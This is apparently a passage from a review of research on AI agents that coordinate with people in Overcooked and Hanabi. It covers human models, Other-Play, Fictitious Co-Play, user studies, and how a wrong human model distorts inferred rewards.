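This planner outscored the trained agents when paired with a copy of itself, but its score fell far below what was possible when it was paired with the proxy. Much of the drop seemed to come from timing, because the plans relied on perfect movement and human play is much slower.

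The second planner took a model of its partner as input and planned around the moves it predicted. When Carroll and colleagues gave it the proxy's own policy, it did much better than the first planner. When they gave it the training clone's policy and paired it with the proxy, it got stuck in loops, which could last for the rest of the game, and earned little or nothing.

The failure occurred because the researchers made every player deterministic to keep the calculation manageable, so the same situation always led to the same action. If the planner wrongly predicts that the proxy will step aside, and nothing else in the kitchen changes, the planner makes the same prediction again, the proxy stays put again, and they repeat this forever. Players with some randomness in their choices would eventually break out of the loop.

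This is weak evidence about how planners would do with people, who don't repeat themselves so exactly. Planning also took so much computation that the researchers tested it in only two kitchens, in games of 100 timesteps, and multiplied the scores by four. The test does show that the two clones differed enough to matter, since one was useless to the planner as a model of the other. As the paper's abstract states, a human model helped planning only when it was exactly right.

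### Sixty people

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 on Mechanical Turk for the study with real partners. The design was between-subjects, so each person played with only one kind of agent (self-play, population-trained or human-model). An even split would put 20 people with each kind. Everyone played all five kitchens, in the same order as the people whose games were used to train the clones. The study did not include the planners or the imitation agent.

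The human-model agent scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Carroll and colleagues tested the overall difference with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and found it significant (F(2, 224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, the human-model agent scored significantly higher than the agents trained by self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). In some kitchens, a person playing with the human-model agent also scored significantly higher than two people playing together.

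The F value gives a rough idea of how much the agent mattered. The share of the remaining variation that the choice of agent explains, once the analysis has accounted for its other factors, is

2F / (2F + 224) = 12.98 / 236.98,

or about 5%. The lead was real enough to detect, but most of the variation among games came from somewhere else, presumably including the people.

Several features of the study make the evidence weaker than the p-values suggest. Each person played up to five games, and the figure of 224 shows that the analysis counted games rather than people. Someone who plays well in one kitchen probably plays well in the next, so 60 people playing five games each provide less information than 300 people playing one. The kitchens also came in a fixed order, and a reviewer of Carroll and colleagues' submission pointed out that people might improve from one kitchen to the next, which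 would make differences between kitchens hard to interpret. Another reviewer noticed that in the submitted chart of the user study, the agents' error bars separated in only two kitchens. The overall test can still be significant because it pools the kitchens, but the evidence for a lead in any single kitchen is weaker.

Carroll and colleagues also removed 41 games after inspecting them: 15 with the population-trained agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the human-model agent. Some were broken or incomplete. In many others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The participants knew they were playing with an AI system, and the researchers suspected that these people were trying to find out where it would fail.

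With these games left in, the result was F(2, 250) = 4.10. The paper reports this as p < .01, but those values correspond to a p of about .018. The lead over population-based training remained significant, while the lead over self-play was just short of significance (p = .06).

Excluding people who weren't trying to play is defensible, and the exclusions removed similar numbers of games for each of the three agents, so they don't appear to favor one of them. But real users are sometimes uncooperative too, the paper gives no fixed rule for what counted as uncooperative, and a person may stop cooperating because an agent doesn't adapt. The evidence that agents trained with a human model play better with real people than self-play agents do therefore depends partly on how one treats uncooperative players.

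### The two experiments side by side

The lead was large with the proxy but smaller with people. Other things changed besides the partner, so the difference does not isolate how much the simulated human added to the lead.

| | With the proxy | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | One clone per kitchen | 60 people, each with one kind of agent |
| Can the partner learn during play? | No | Yes |
| Training settings of the agents | Improved after the user study | Earlier versions |
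| Human-model agent compared with its rivals | Much better | Better in three kitchens, about level with the best rival in two |
| Gold standard | An agent trained with the proxy itself | None |

After running both experiments, Carroll and colleagues found better training settings and updated the simulated results, but did not repeat the study with people. The agents in the two sets of results were therefore trained with the same methods but different settings. The better settings might have widened or narrowed the lead with people, depending on which agents gained most from them.

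The games with people also lack a gold standard. With the proxy, researchers can calculate how much of a poor score comes from the partner's limits. They can't train an agent with a real person for millions of timesteps, so they have no comparable estimate of the best possible score with that person. A low score may come from an agent that doesn't adapt to its partner or from an inexperienced player.

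Carroll and colleagues speculate that the quality of the clones explains some of the pattern across kitchens. In Cramped Room, in Coordination Ring and from one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, both the clone and the training worked well, and the human-model agent beat its rivals and the human pairs. From the other starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, training went badly and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clones were poor models of people, so the agent had learned to expect the wrong things from its partner. These results are consistent with the benefit coming from an accurate human model, but five kitchens that differ in many other ways can't establish that.

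### Did people adapt to the stubborn agents?

Carroll and colleagues guess that the lead shrank because people can learn how an agent behaves and work around it, while the proxy cannot. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents would take only one route to the serving area, even when a person was standing in a corner on that route. People could work this out and keep the corner clear. In Coordination Ring, the agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way. This adaptation mainly helps the agents trained without a human model, because people have less to adapt to with the human-model agent.

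The proxy certainly cannot learn a partner's habits during a game, because it has no record of earlier moves. But this explanation also requires evidence that people did learn those habits, and that they learned enough to account for the smaller lead.

The human-model agent's lead over the self-play agent is L = H − S, where H and S are their respective average scores. L can shrink because S rises, H falls, or both. Adaptation would mainly raise S. H could fall if the human-model agent lost some of its advantage with partners who resembled its training clone less than the proxy did.

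Comparing the raw scores from the two experiments wouldn't distinguish between these possibilities. Real people may be better or worse cooks than the proxy, which would shift H and S together, and the agents' training settings had also changed. A better test would track deliveries within each game. If people adapt to stubborn agents, pairs with a self-play agent should deliver more soups late in a game than early, and should improve faster than pairs with the human-model agent. The paper reports only totals for whole games, so its only evidence for adaptation is the researchers' observations.

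A game of 400 timesteps leaves a person little time to learn an agent's habits. If adaptation narrowed the lead, more time together might narrow it further, and an agent that looks better in a short test might not be better for someone who uses it every day. Longer studies could test this. The human-model agent is also poorly prepared for a partner who learns, because it trained with a clone that never changed.

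### Errors that both clones share

The lead in simulation may also have been too large because the two clones were alike. Splitting the recordings between them guards against overfitting to particular recordings, but not against errors that both clones share.

Suppose the training clone departs from real human behavior by *s* + *e₁* and the proxy by *s* + *e₂*. The terms *e₁* and *e₂* come from which games happened to land in which group, so they are unrelated. If the human-model agent learns to exploit *e₁*, it gains nothing with the proxy, and the mistake shows up in the test. The shared term *s* comes from everything the clones have in common: the filtered pool of players, the 64 numbers, the lack of memory, and the random action after three stuck timesteps. An agent that learns to exploit *s* also gains with the proxy, but the exploit may not work with people.

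For example, an agent could learn to stand still and wait when a clone blocks its way, because the clone will soon make a random move. This works as well with the proxy as it did in training, but a person in the same corridor may also be standing still and waiting. Carroll and colleagues do not report this habit, but nothing in the simulation would have discouraged it. The self-play agents had no contact with either clone, so they could not benefit from *s*.

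Ordonez (2022) ran into this problem in a bachelor's thesis, *Fictional Co-Play for Human-Agent Collaboration*, which reused the 2019 code and human proxy in Cramped Room. When paired with the proxy, an agent trained with a varied set of programs scored slightly higher than the self-play and population-trained agents, but lower than the human-model agent. Ordonez attributes the human-model agent's lead to training with a clone "very similar to the human proxy". The thesis does not test this explanation, and small-scale training may have lowered the newer agent's score.

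Strouse and colleagues repeated the simulated experiment and showed that its result was not specific to the 2019 recordings. They collected five new human games per kitchen and again used half the data for a training clone and half for a proxy. They also changed the learning algorithm and gave their agents images of the kitchen. When paired with the proxy, the agent trained with a clone again scored significantly higher than the self-play agent. Their design still has the same weakness, because both clones were fitted by the same method to data from the same pool of players. The repetition makes *e₁* and *e₂* a less likely explanation but provides no evidence about *s*.

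The study with people is the real test, and the human-model agent passed it in part. If its lead had come entirely from shared errors, the lead should have disappeared when people replaced the proxy. Carroll and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted what people did in the games with agents. They used cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the person's actual move, so lower is better. The clones predicted people reasonably well, while the self-play and population-trained agents did badly when used as human models.

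The comparison made the self-play and population-trained agents look better than they were. A model that gives almost no probability to a move that happens receives an enormous penalty, so the researchers set a minimum probability of 0.001, which caps the penalty for any one move at about 6.9. The cap helped these agents most because they were most often confident and wrong. The clones clearly captured something about people, although Carroll and colleagues found that they predicted real partners much worse than they predicted the proxy. How much of the simulated lead came from *s* remains unknown.

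### Human habits or plain variety

Carroll and colleagues raise another possible objection to their own conclusion. The training clone behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so the human-model agent encounters a wider variety of situations when it practices with the clone. Perhaps that variety is what helps, and it "doesn't matter whether BC [the training clone] models real humans or not".

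Whether researchers need human data depends on which explanation is right. If agents need to learn human habits, researchers have to record people, and better recordings should produce better partners. If agents only need variety, a sufficiently mixed set of programs could replace the human data. Both explanations predict that the human-model agent will beat self-play, with the proxy and with people, so the main results can't show which is right.

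Carroll and colleagues thought the variety explanation unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should make an agent more robust than self-play does, yet the population-trained agents had the same trouble with the proxy and with people. The first planner can cope with any situation, yet it also did badly when its partner wasn't perfect.

The first piece of evidence is weak because the population contained only three agents, which had learned together. Strouse and colleagues point out that agents trained together in a common-payoff game tend to play alike, so practice with such a population may offer little more variety than practice with oneself. The planner's losses are better evidence, because unfamiliar situations could not have caused them. They must have come from its assumptions about its partner. But this shows only that wrong assumptions about a partner harm a planner.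 The human-aware planner meant to show the benefit of a learned human model failed unless its model matched its partner exactly.

The 2019 experiments did not include the training partner needed for a direct test, one as unpredictable as the clone but without human habits. A simple candidate would be a self-play agent that makes random moves at a suitable rate. If an agent trained with this partner had matched the human-model agent, the human recordings would have added nothing. If it had fallen well short, variety alone could not have explained the result.

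Carroll and colleagues accepted that trial-and-error learning across a wide enough set of situations might recover most of the lost performance. They proposed training one agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. They also suggested adding several human models to a population, which they said need not be accurate as long as together they cover the range of what people do. Other researchers later tried varying both the kitchens and the partners, beginning in 2021 with agents that practiced with many different programs and used no human data.

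## Agents trained without human data, 2020–2021

Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether their agent did well with people because it had practiced with a model of people or because its practice partner varied its behavior. One way to find out is to train an agent without human recordings and then pair it with people. Researchers did this for the card game Hanabi in 2020 and for Overcooked in 2021.

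### Hanabi and its private codes

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each color, in order from 1 to 5. The deck has 50 cards, and each color has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Players hold their cards facing outward, so they see everyone's hand except their own.

On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives another player a hint. To give a hint, a player names a color or a rank and points out every card in the other player's hand that matches it. The group starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint, and regains one by discarding a card or completing a stack. The group loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and the game ends when all three are gone. The group scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules, a group that loses its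 last life scores zero, but many researchers let it keep its points.

In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a test for AI research. They calculated that players can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify all 25 cards by both color and rank. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than it literally states, and even beginners do this in their first game. If your partner points out a single red card in your hand, and the only good reason to mention it is that you can play it now, you play it.

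Self-play agents also learn to put extra meaning into their hints, but their codes can be arbitrary. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used color hints to mean its partner could probably discard the fourth card. Another used different colors to indicate which card to play. The self-play score doesn't reward a code that a stranger could guess over an arbitrary one.

They proposed measuring separately how well an agent plays with copies of itself and how well it plays with unfamiliar teammates from a varied pool of agents kept out of its training. Before each test with unfamiliar teammates, the agent would receive recordings of ten games those teammates had played among themselves, so it could learn their conventions.

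None of the learned agents that Bard and colleagues tested could use such recordings, so a mixed pair did well only if its agents' codes happened to match. The ten best agents from 50 training runs of the two-player game scored 20 or more with their own copies. Their scores fell sharply when they played with one another, and some scored almost nothing with every other agent. The scoring rule explains part of the drop, because a pair that loses all three lives gets zero even if it has already played ten cards correctly. But the agents also misread each other often enough to lose all three lives.

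Bard and colleagues used hand-written programs with human-style conventions as a benchmark instead of testing their agents with people. They had noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which would bias any comparison. One of these programs, SmartBot, keeps track of what each player can know about their cards and assumes that its partner follows the same rules. SmartBot crashed when paired with their learned agents, because the agents made moves that its rules treat as impossible, and after simple repairs the pairs scored zero.

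### Shuffling the colors

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, changed self-play so that arbitrary codes no longer help. They introduced the idea with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The players earn a lever's reward if they both pull it, and nothing otherwise.

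A self-play agent settles on one of the nine 1-point levers, because its copy always pulls the same one. An agent from another training run has probably settled on a different lever, since nothing distinguishes the nine. Two such agents match one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average. They would earn 0.9 every time if they both pulled the 0.9-point lever, but self-play agents never settle on it because an agent and its copy can earn 1 point by matching on another lever.

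Self-play looks for the policies that maximize J(π₁, π₂), the average score when one player follows π₁ and the other follows π₂. Other-Play looks for the policies that maximize

the average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

Here φ is a relabeling of the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged, and training draws a new φ at random for each game. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine 1-point levers but can't swap any of them with the 0.9 lever. An agent that pulls a particular 1-point lever now matches its relabeled partner only one time in nine, so the 0.9 lever becomes the best choice.

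In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the five colors, which have 120 possible orders. They could not shuffle the ranks, because players must stack them in order from 1 to 5. Before each training game, the program randomly relabeled the colors, separately for each player. It applied each player's relabeling to everything that player saw and did, so the cards, stacks and hints still matched one another.

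An agent might start using red hints to mean "play your newest card" and blue hints to mean "discard your oldest card". In ordinary self-play, its copy would learn the same code and the pair would score more. With the colors shuffled, a hint that one copy gives as red may appear to the other as any of the five colors. The partner can still see which cards share a color and whether that color's stack needs them, but it can't tell from the color which instruction to follow. The code therefore doesn't raise the score, and training doesn't reinforce it.

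Shuffling the colors doesn't eliminate every arbitrary code. Hu and colleagues found an agent that used a hint of any color to tell its partner to play the fifth card. Relabeling the colors doesn't affect this rule, because it is the same for every color.

"'Other-Play' for Zero-Shot Coordination" also proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the designer of the partner can do no better than use it too. The proof assumes that the two sides share no labels or customs that would help them choose between equivalent options. People often share such customs. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both think of the same landmark, and experienced Hanabi players have conventions about which card to play first. Other-Play replaces the person with a copy of the agent that sees the colors shuffled, so it prepares the agent for a partner that trained the same way and has no customs.

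### Better scores with strangers

To test the method, Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents in each of four ways, using four network designs and three random seeds. In two of the four, they also trained the agent to predict whether each of its cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. They measured cross-play by having agents from separate training runs play together for 10,000 games per pair.

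| Training method | Score with its own copy | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods scored equally well in self-play, so self-play scores couldn't have revealed the problem. Card prediction alone raised the cross-play score slightly more than shuffling alone did, so both changes contributed to the best agents' scores. Hu and colleagues think card prediction encourages agents to act on a hint's literal meaning.

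"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination (2020) called cross-play a "cheap proxy" for play with people, on the grounds that an agent that can't work with others trained by the same method is unlikely to work with a human. Its human test compared an agent chosen by cross-play score with the best published self-play agent.

The human test involved 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with each of the two agents, in random order and without any information about either one. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, so neither agent got easier cards.

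People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and lost on three (p = .004). These averages include points from games in which the pair lost all its lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. If those games had been scored as zero, the self-play agent would have averaged at most 3.75, because only three of its 20 games could have earned points.

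The published self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds. By that measure, it already played well with unfamiliar partners and was only about a point behind the average for the best Other-Play group. With people, the difference was 6.6 points. The two cross-play scores are not strictly comparable because the Other-Play agents also differed in network design. Still, a good cross-play score did not guarantee a good score with people. This result is consistent with Hu and colleagues' description of high cross-play as a necessary condition for success with people.

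### The same people with two teammates

The self-play agent that Other-Play had beaten was a weak baseline, since it lost 85% of its games. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared Other-Play with SmartBot, which had the highest self-play score of any rule-based program in their survey. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it. According to the researcher Ross Allen, in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of the study, they expected this because of Other-Play's record with unfamiliar AI partners.

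The study's 29 participants each played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. Siu and colleagues varied the order of the agents between participants. After every game, participants rated statements such as "I understand the agent's intentions" on a seven-point scale. At the end, they compared the two agents directly.

The choice of agent made no significant difference to the score (p = .709), despite the expected advantage for Other-Play. This doesn't prove that the agents were equally good, because there were only 174 games, Hanabi scores depend heavily on the cards, and the researchers didn't match the decks as Hu and colleagues had done. Individual results also varied widely. One participant's totals with the two agents differed by 57 points, out of a possible 75 with each.

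The ratings were much clearer. Participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it easier to understand. They also thought it understood them better and was the better player. Seven of the eight direct comparisons significantly favored SmartBot. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reports that all 29 participants preferred it.

The exception was the question of which agent demanded more mental effort, on which participants were split. The answers are hard to interpret because some participants' comments suggest that working with Other-Play took little effort once they had given up on it. After the agent ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

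Low scores can't explain the dislike of Other-Play. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with it, one of them twice, yet all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced rated Other-Play lower on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding than the other ten did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognizing familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner prevents. They also point out that human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterward, whereas Other-Play prepares an agent for a partner trained the same way.

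The study compared only two agents, so it can't show that people prefer rule-based agents in general. Participants also played only three games with each agent. Their scores rose significantly between the first set of games and the second, so they were still learning, and more time might have made Other-Play's habits easier to follow. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to treat the score as a measure of how good a partner an agent is. An agent that people can't understand may score well in a short study, but they are unlikely to keep using it if they have a choice.

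The result also shows that simulated partners can badly mislead researchers about a particular agent. SmartBot had crashed or scored zero with the learned agents of Bard and colleagues, while Other-Play had the best cross-play record in the field. Anyone choosing between them on that evidence would have chosen Other-Play, the agent people disliked. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) included Other-Play as a known case of an agent that scores well with AI partners but gets poor ratings from people.

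Researchers have since found better ways to measure people's opinions of a partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents two questionnaires developed in three studies with 409 people. One of the studies used a cooperative card game. One questionnaire covers how cooperative the partner seemed, and the other covers whether the pair felt like a team. Both have versions for human partners, so researchers can compare people and programs on the same scale.

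### Ninety-six practice partners

Strouse and colleagues trained agents to play Overcooked without human data using a different method, Fictitious Co-Play, which gives the agent many partners that differ in conventions and skill. The name refers to fictitious self-play, a method for competitive games in which an agent practices against earlier versions of itself.

In the first of two training stages, 32 agents learned by self-play, each with a different random seed and no contact with the others, so they could settle on different conventions, such as which way to walk around a ring-shaped kitchen. Strouse and colleagues saved copies of each agent throughout its training and kept three of them, the untrained agent, the agent when it earned about half its final reward, and the fully trained agent. This gave 96 partners at three levels of skill. The less skilled ones needed no extra training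 because they were saved while the skilled ones were being trained.

In the second stage, a new agent trains as a best response to all 96 partners, playing each practice game with one chosen at random. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. Its memory of earlier moments in the game lets it adjust to what its partner does.

The method uses more computation instead of recordings of people. Each agent trained for a billion timesteps, so the full procedure takes about 33 billion. The rival agent trained with a behavior clone, which was built from only 12,000 timesteps of human recordings per kitchen.

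Strouse and colleagues first tested the agents with simulated partners, in games of 540 timesteps. The Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than the self-play agent, the human-model agent and an agent from a population of 32 agents that had learned together. It did so with a human proxy, 60 new self-play agents of varying design and skill, and untrained agents.

The Fictitious Co-Play agent's results with self-play and untrained partners are less surprising, because the same procedure had produced its training partners. Its result with the human proxy is more important, because it scored higher than the human-model agent without having trained with either clone. Any unrealistic behavior that the proxy shared with the training clone would have favored the human-model agent.

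Further tests showed which kinds of variety mattered. In one, Strouse and colleagues used only the 32 fully trained partners, without their earlier versions. In others, they varied the partners' network designs. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game.

| Practice partners | With the human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three skill levels | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
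| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Three skill levels, varied designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained only, varied designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier versions cut deliveries with the proxy by more than half. Using varied network designs recovered some of the lost deliveries, but gave no further improvement when the earlier versions were included.

The number of separate training runs mattered less. With the proxy, the agent averaged 8.4 deliveries when its partners came from four runs, 10.2 with 16 runs, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128. Four runs saved at three skill levels provide only 12 partners, but practice with them produced a much better agent than practice with 32 experts. At least with this proxy, practice with weak partners helped more than practice with many skilled ones. This makes sense if the main problem with self-play agents is that they have never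 dealt with a slow or confused partner.

### Games with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues used the simulated scores to help choose which agents people would play with, and scores with the human proxy to set the population size at 32. An agent that people would have liked but that did badly with simulated partners might never have reached the human study. The study compared only the selected agents, so it can't show whether a better one was left out.

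The 114 participants, recruited online in the United States, first read instructions and practiced alone. Each then played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five kitchens, with the kitchens in random order. The four games in each kitchen were with four different agents. After every second game, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned 10 cents for each soup they delivered. The average bonus was $6.74, so participants delivered an average of about 67 soups each, or between three and four per game.

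This design avoids some weaknesses of the 2019 study. Participants played with several kinds of agent and could compare them directly. The random order also reduces the risk of mistaking the effect of practice for a difference between kitchens. The statistical analysis accounted for the correlation between games played by the same person.

Human-agent pairs delivered significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with the human-model, population or self-play agent (p < .001 for each comparison). In each kitchen, the Fictitious Co-Play agent did at least as well as the others. It also clearly beat the version trained only with skilled partners, so training with partners' earlier versions helped with real people as well as with the human proxy.

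Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to every other agent. Their preference for it over the human-model agent was only just significant (p = .047), though the difference in deliveries was clear. In two kitchens, participants sometimes preferred a different agent.

The human-model agent and the population agent did not differ significantly in deliveries, but people significantly preferred the human-model agent (p = .003). As in Hanabi, the score did not capture something that mattered to the people playing, and the study doesn't establish what it was. Participants often praised partners who adapted to them or took on a distinct job, but it is unclear from the published comments which agents they meant.

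Strouse and colleagues also analyzed how the players moved. People spent much of their time standing still, which a self-play agent would rarely encounter when training with a skilled copy of itself. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved about 35% of the time overall, and more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. This suggests that its partners blocked it less often. One participant reported that some partners knew to go around, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

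In kitchens with two pots, people used both about equally, and so did the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which used its preferred pot about 55% of the time. The other agents strongly favored one pot. Carroll and colleagues had described this preference in their self-play agents in 2019 but had not measured it.

### What changed in the reading of 2019

The new results confirmed that self-play agents make poor partners for people, and that practice with a human model helps. When paired with people, the human-model agent again delivered significantly more soups than the self-play agent. But Fictitious Co-Play, which used no human recordings, did better than both in this game.

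This supports the idea, which Carroll and colleagues had considered unlikely, that an agent mainly needs varied partners. They doubted it partly because population training had not helped, but they had tried it with only three agents. In the newer study, population training used 32 agents and did significantly better than self-play. When paired with people, its agents delivered about as many soups as the human-model agent. The two studies also differed in other ways, such as whether a single agent learned all five kitchens, so population size may not fully explain the different results.

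The newer study compared 96 varied partners with a single clone, fitted to even fewer recordings than in 2019. An agent trained with many clones of different people would have had both variety and human habits, but the study did not include one, so it does not show that human habits are unimportant. Strouse and colleagues mention earlier work in which practice with several clones made an agent more robust with simulated partners, and they suggest testing the combination with people.

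The method also makes assumptions about people. Strouse and colleagues decided that partners should vary in skill and convention, and they chose which saved versions to keep. They acknowledge that selecting partners by hand can introduce researchers' biases. Their choices suited Overcooked, where people differ in how fast they play and which way they walk. But all 96 partners were trained on the same reward, for making soup, so they would not have prepared the agent for people with aims that the reward didn't capture.

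This kind of variety probably helps less in Hanabi than in Overcooked. In the lever game, fully trained self-play partners would all pull 1-point levers, never the 0.9 lever. A best response to them would pull whichever 1-point lever was most common among them, and an agent from another population would probably pull a different one. An Overcooked player can watch a partner for a few seconds and adjust, but two strangers who pull a lever once cannot. Hanabi falls in between, since players can learn from each other's moves but may lose a life with each mistake. Hu and colleagues had tried training populations of agents for Hanabi, but the agents did not do well in cross-play. Strouse and colleagues also expect that complex games might require unrealistically many partners.

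Even a very simple model of people could still be useful there. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, recorded 376 of the author's own decisions in Hanabi. The agent judged each possible move by 12 factors that Kantack had chosen with the help of other players, such as the chance that a card was playable. Kantack first adjusted the weights of these factors to imitate the recorded decisions, and the resulting clone matched 64% of them. A second version then learned the weights that scored best when playing with the clone.

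This second version adapted to its partner instead of copying it. It put more weight on discarding, so the human had to discard less. It also became less likely to assume that a card its partner pointed out was playable, because the clone sometimes pointed out cards that weren't. In a contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, seven agents played with 21 people they had not trained with. Kantack's agent won with an average of 16.5 points, four points ahead of a leading learned agent. The result shows that a rough model of one person was good enough to help build a partner for many others. It can't show how much the clone contributed, because the rival agents differed in much more than their practice partners, and the 12 hand-picked factors also contained a good deal of human knowledge.

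*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes tests in which Hanabi agents built with human data played with people ranging from newcomers to players with more than 500 hours of experience. The agents tended to work better with the less experienced players, though the groups were small. Experts still scored clearly higher with other experts than with any of the agents.

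## What a wrong human model does to inferred rewards, from 2019

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a near option with a reward of 1 and a far option with a reward of 3. They prefer the larger reward, but they don't plan far enough ahead to reach it, so they pick the near option 95% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know the rewards records these choices and interprets them with the Boltzmann-rational model.

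The odds of the near choice are 0.95/0.05 = 19. At β = 1, the researcher concludes that the near option is worth ln 19, or 2.94 units, more than the far one, when it is actually worth 2 units less. Another positive β won't fix the sign, because the inferred difference, ln 19 / β, would still be positive. A negative β would give the right sign here but the wrong sign for every choice between two nearby options, where this person chooses well.

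More data makes the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. At β = 1, a near choice has a probability of 95% under the wrong conclusion (near is better by 2.94) and 12% under the truth (far is better by 2), so each near choice multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong conclusion by about 8. If the researcher starts out considering both equally likely, ten near choices make the wrong conclusion seem about a billion times more likely than the truth.

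An assistant that acts on this inferred reward always takes the near option and earns 1 each time. The person earns 1.1 on average because they occasionally choose the far option. An assistant that ignored the recordings and tossed a coin would earn 2 on average.

A researcher who knew how far ahead the person looks would conclude much less. The person can't see the far option, so their choices carry no information about its value. To learn that value, the researcher would have to watch the person start from somewhere close enough to see it.

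From 2019, several groups measured how much a wrong human model harms reward inference. They mostly used simulated people so they could compare the inferred reward with the one they had programmed.

### Learning the bias from data

Researchers who don't know which bias a person has could try to learn it from behavior. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this with a neural network that imitates the steps of a planning algorithm. The network takes a map and a reward and predicts what the person will do. Once it has learned how someone plans, a program can adjust the reward until the predicted actions match the recorded ones.

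Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behavior alone cannot separate a person's reward from their way of planning, so Shah and colleagues added the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one version of their method, they also gave a neural network some tasks with known rewards, so that it could learn how the person plans before inferring rewards in other tasks. In another version, without known rewards, they first trained the network to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

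The tests used random mazes of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward. Twelve simulated people demonstrated how to move through them: an optimal planner, five biased planners, and a noisy version of each. Of the biased planners, one was short-sighted, two discounted the future hyperbolically, and one was overconfident and one underconfident about where a move would take them. The score is the reward an optimal planner earns when it pursues the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

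| How the method modeled the person | Average of all twelve | Short-sighted | Short-sighted and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 77.0 | 90.8 |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5 | 81.0 | 95.6 |
| Learned, starting from optimal planning | 86.4 | 82.6 | 91.9 |
| Learned, with neither aid | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average, but it did not help with the short-sighted planner unless that planner was also noisy. When the method had neither known rewards nor a start from optimal planning, the rewards it inferred were useless. Yet this unaided version predicted behavior better, getting 72% of the optimal planner's moves right in new mazes, compared with 64% for the version that started from optimal planning. This is a clear case of the problem Christiano had described, in which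 a model predicts people well but is wrong about what they want.

The network also made the method less accurate, because it only approximates planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, the score for the optimal planner rose from about 87% to 98.1%. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases, but in their full results the exact calculation was the better choice only when its assumption about noise was roughly right. It scored between 87.5% and 98.9% with the biased planners that had no noise, but under 10% with two of the noisy ones, and its average was only 71.9%.

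Shah and colleagues call the lack of real people a core limitation. They chose the biases themselves, and each simulated person kept the same bias throughout and supplied 8,000 demonstrations, far more than a real person is likely to give.

### When irrational behavior is easier to read

The researcher in the near-and-far example reached a false conclusion only because their model of the person was wrong. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) separated the effect of a bias from the effect of modeling it wrongly. They explain that they could not test this on real people, because researchers can't assign someone a bias and have no independent record of what that person wants. Asking people what they want would not give a reliable record, since biases may affect their answers too.

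The researchers began with the standard equation for planning, in which the value of a situation is the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. They changed one part of it at a time to produce eight kinds of irrational planner. For example, one planned only a few steps ahead, and another overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

Their tests used three environments:

- 20 randomly generated problems, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible rewards;
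- a 5-by-5 grid of slippery ice with holes, two goals and 25 possible rewards;
- a driving simulation in which a car merges between two others, with four possible weights on keeping to a target speed.

They measured the result by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the inference gives to the true reward, so lower is better.

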